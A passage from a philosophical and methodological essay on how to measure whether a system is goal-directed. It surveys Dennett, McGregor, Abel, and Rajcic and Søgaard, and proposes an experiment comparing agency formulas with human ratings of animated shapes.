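On Dennett's view, whether a system has goals depends on how well we can predict it by assuming that it does. In *True Believers*, he imagines a human competing to predict events against a Martian who can use only physics. They both hear a woman on the telephone learn that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and ask him to pick up some wine. The human easily predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle, which the Martian could work out only by an enormous calculation. The human does well because the prediction comes true, regardless of whether other people agree with it.

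If Dennett is right, researchers should ask people for predictions and check them against what happens next. A survey in which most people said that a lectern wants to stay put would not be evidence that it has a goal. Predictive success, however, depends on who is predicting. Xu and Rivera take the intentional stance to mean, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. But it can still be a fact that a given observer predicts a given system better by assuming it has a goal. Researchers need to say which observer they mean, and human beings are one reasonable choice.

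McGregor and colleagues study when a system can be treated as if it were an agent, and leave open whether being a true agent requires anything more. They regard mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour rather than as competing hypotheses. If they are right, participants asked "agent or device?" could sensibly answer "both", so it would be better to ask them how well each description fits.

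Ratings can't confirm or refute their theorems, which are about the goals and beliefs that are consistent with a system's behaviour. One of their results shows that the same behaviour can be consistent with different beliefs. Suppose a lost hiker sends up a flare that a ranger has a 90% chance of seeing. If the ranger saw it, nothing else the hiker does matters, so she should act as though the ranger missed it and light a fire. One onlooker could say that she thinks the flare failed, and another that she thinks it probably worked and is making sure. The fire fits both descriptions equally well. If most people preferred one of them, that would be evidence about how people explain behaviour, not about the hiker.

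Human ratings might help rank different attributions, which McGregor and colleagues' framework can't do. They suspect that the ranking depends on the limits on a system's memory and reasoning. People's preferences could suggest possible ways to rank attributions, but the theory assumes knowledge of how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs, and a person who sees one clip has much less information than that.

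Abel and colleagues, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four choices:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin;
- which variables to use in deciding whether it causes its own actions;
- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal;
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have that as its goal, unless the frame excludes such goals as trivial. When a person uses a stick, the system might include the stick or only the person.

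Two participants who rate a thermostat's agency differently may have drawn its boundary in different places, one around the box on the wall and the other around the box, the heater and the person who set the dial. An experimenter who doesn't specify which system to rate can't tell whether they disagree about anything else. Researchers might also use human ratings to identify and adopt the frame that people ordinarily use. But they would then have chosen to follow human practice, so the ratings couldn't be independent evidence that the frame was right.

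Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. Speed is also relative to a frame, but measuring a car's speed relative to the road is not an arbitrary choice when enforcing a speed limit. Some frames suit a purpose better than others, and they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible way to choose. They give a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work. Even if every measurement needs a frame, some systems may count as agents in every frame that anyone has a reason to use, and researchers could check for this by varying the frame.

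Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, and say that several interpretations can be equally valid if they all predict well. If a score describes only a relation between a system and a model, then a human rating describes only a relation between the system and a person, and has no special authority over a formula. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider it highly subjective to read through an AI system's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, as some researchers do.

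But a relation can be objective. Whether a key opens a lock depends on both, yet it isn't a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard are more convincing when they say that researchers often report the relation as though it were a property of the system alone. They also tried to use the weights of up to 1,000 small neural networks to identify which of two tasks each network had learned, and did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded. However, these networks only sorted data points into classes, and a task that they failed to identify from raw weights might still be detectable in a network's activity or behaviour.

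Rajcic and Søgaard's own proposal is to put systems in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. This avoids asking anyone what a system wants, but researchers still have to decide which features to look for, and presumably they would choose ones that people already associate with having a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a measure can be useful if its users state its assumptions and apply it in appropriate settings, and they could accept human ratings on the same terms.

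### A fair test

An experiment could compare formulas with people's judgments without assuming that either is right. The researchers should write the programs that generate the clips. Some programs would plan towards a goal, including ones that plan badly, use false information or switch goals. Others would follow walls, repeat a fixed pattern, slide until something stops them or wander at random. A few clips should show objects joined by a hidden rod, which are a known source of mistakes.

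Different programs will sometimes produce the same path, which is an advantage. Suppose the researchers generate 1,000 clips from planners and 1,000 from sliding objects, and one straight path appears in 30 of the planner clips and 70 of the sliding-object clips. If those are the only two sources, the correct probability that the path came from a planner is 30%. If people and a formula both give 90%, they agree perfectly but are both far too confident. Correlating the formula's results with people's average ratings can't reveal this error. The 30% depends on the researchers' decision to count planners as agents and sliding objects as non-agents, so they should state that decision.

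The instructions should say only that a shape will move, without mentioning aliens, people or cameras. A separate group could hear a cover story, so that the researchers can measure its effect. Participants would first describe the clip in their own words, then answer two questions:

1. How likely is it that the shape was trying to do something?
2. If it was, what was it trying to do?

The order of the questions matters, because asking what the shape wanted implies that it wanted something. A different group could rate how well a fixed rule would explain the movement, so that nobody has to treat a goal and a fixed rule as mutually exclusive explanations.

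The researchers should show each person some clips twice and publish each person's answers. If someone changes their answer to the same clip, the difference is noise. If two people each give the same answers twice but disagree with each other, they probably have different standards.

Researchers should compare at least four kinds of formula: MEG, the comparison of agents with devices, a two-level model that also includes aimless movement, and simple cues such as regularity, changes of speed or the angle to the nearest object. Every formula that needs a list of goals should use the same list, and researchers should set any adjustable parameters on one set of clips and test the formulas on another. They should include many clips on which the formulas disagree, because otherwise all the formulas could score well, as the two indices for the dots in the room seem to have done.

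Researchers can then compare each formula's results with people's answers and with the correct probabilities. If a formula tracks people's answers even where they depart from the correct probabilities, it has the same biases. It may be a good model of human judgment, but its agreement with people is no reason to trust its results for other systems.

Finally, the clip would pause while the researchers blocked the shape's route or moved the object it seemed to be heading for. Participants and formulas would both predict what the shape would do next. This part of the test doesn't require deciding what counts as an agent, so researchers could also use it on a trained AI system whose goals nobody knows. If people predicted better than the formulas did, researchers would have good reason to use people's judgments to correct the formulas. A formula's disagreement with people would not count against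 it if it predicted better than they did.
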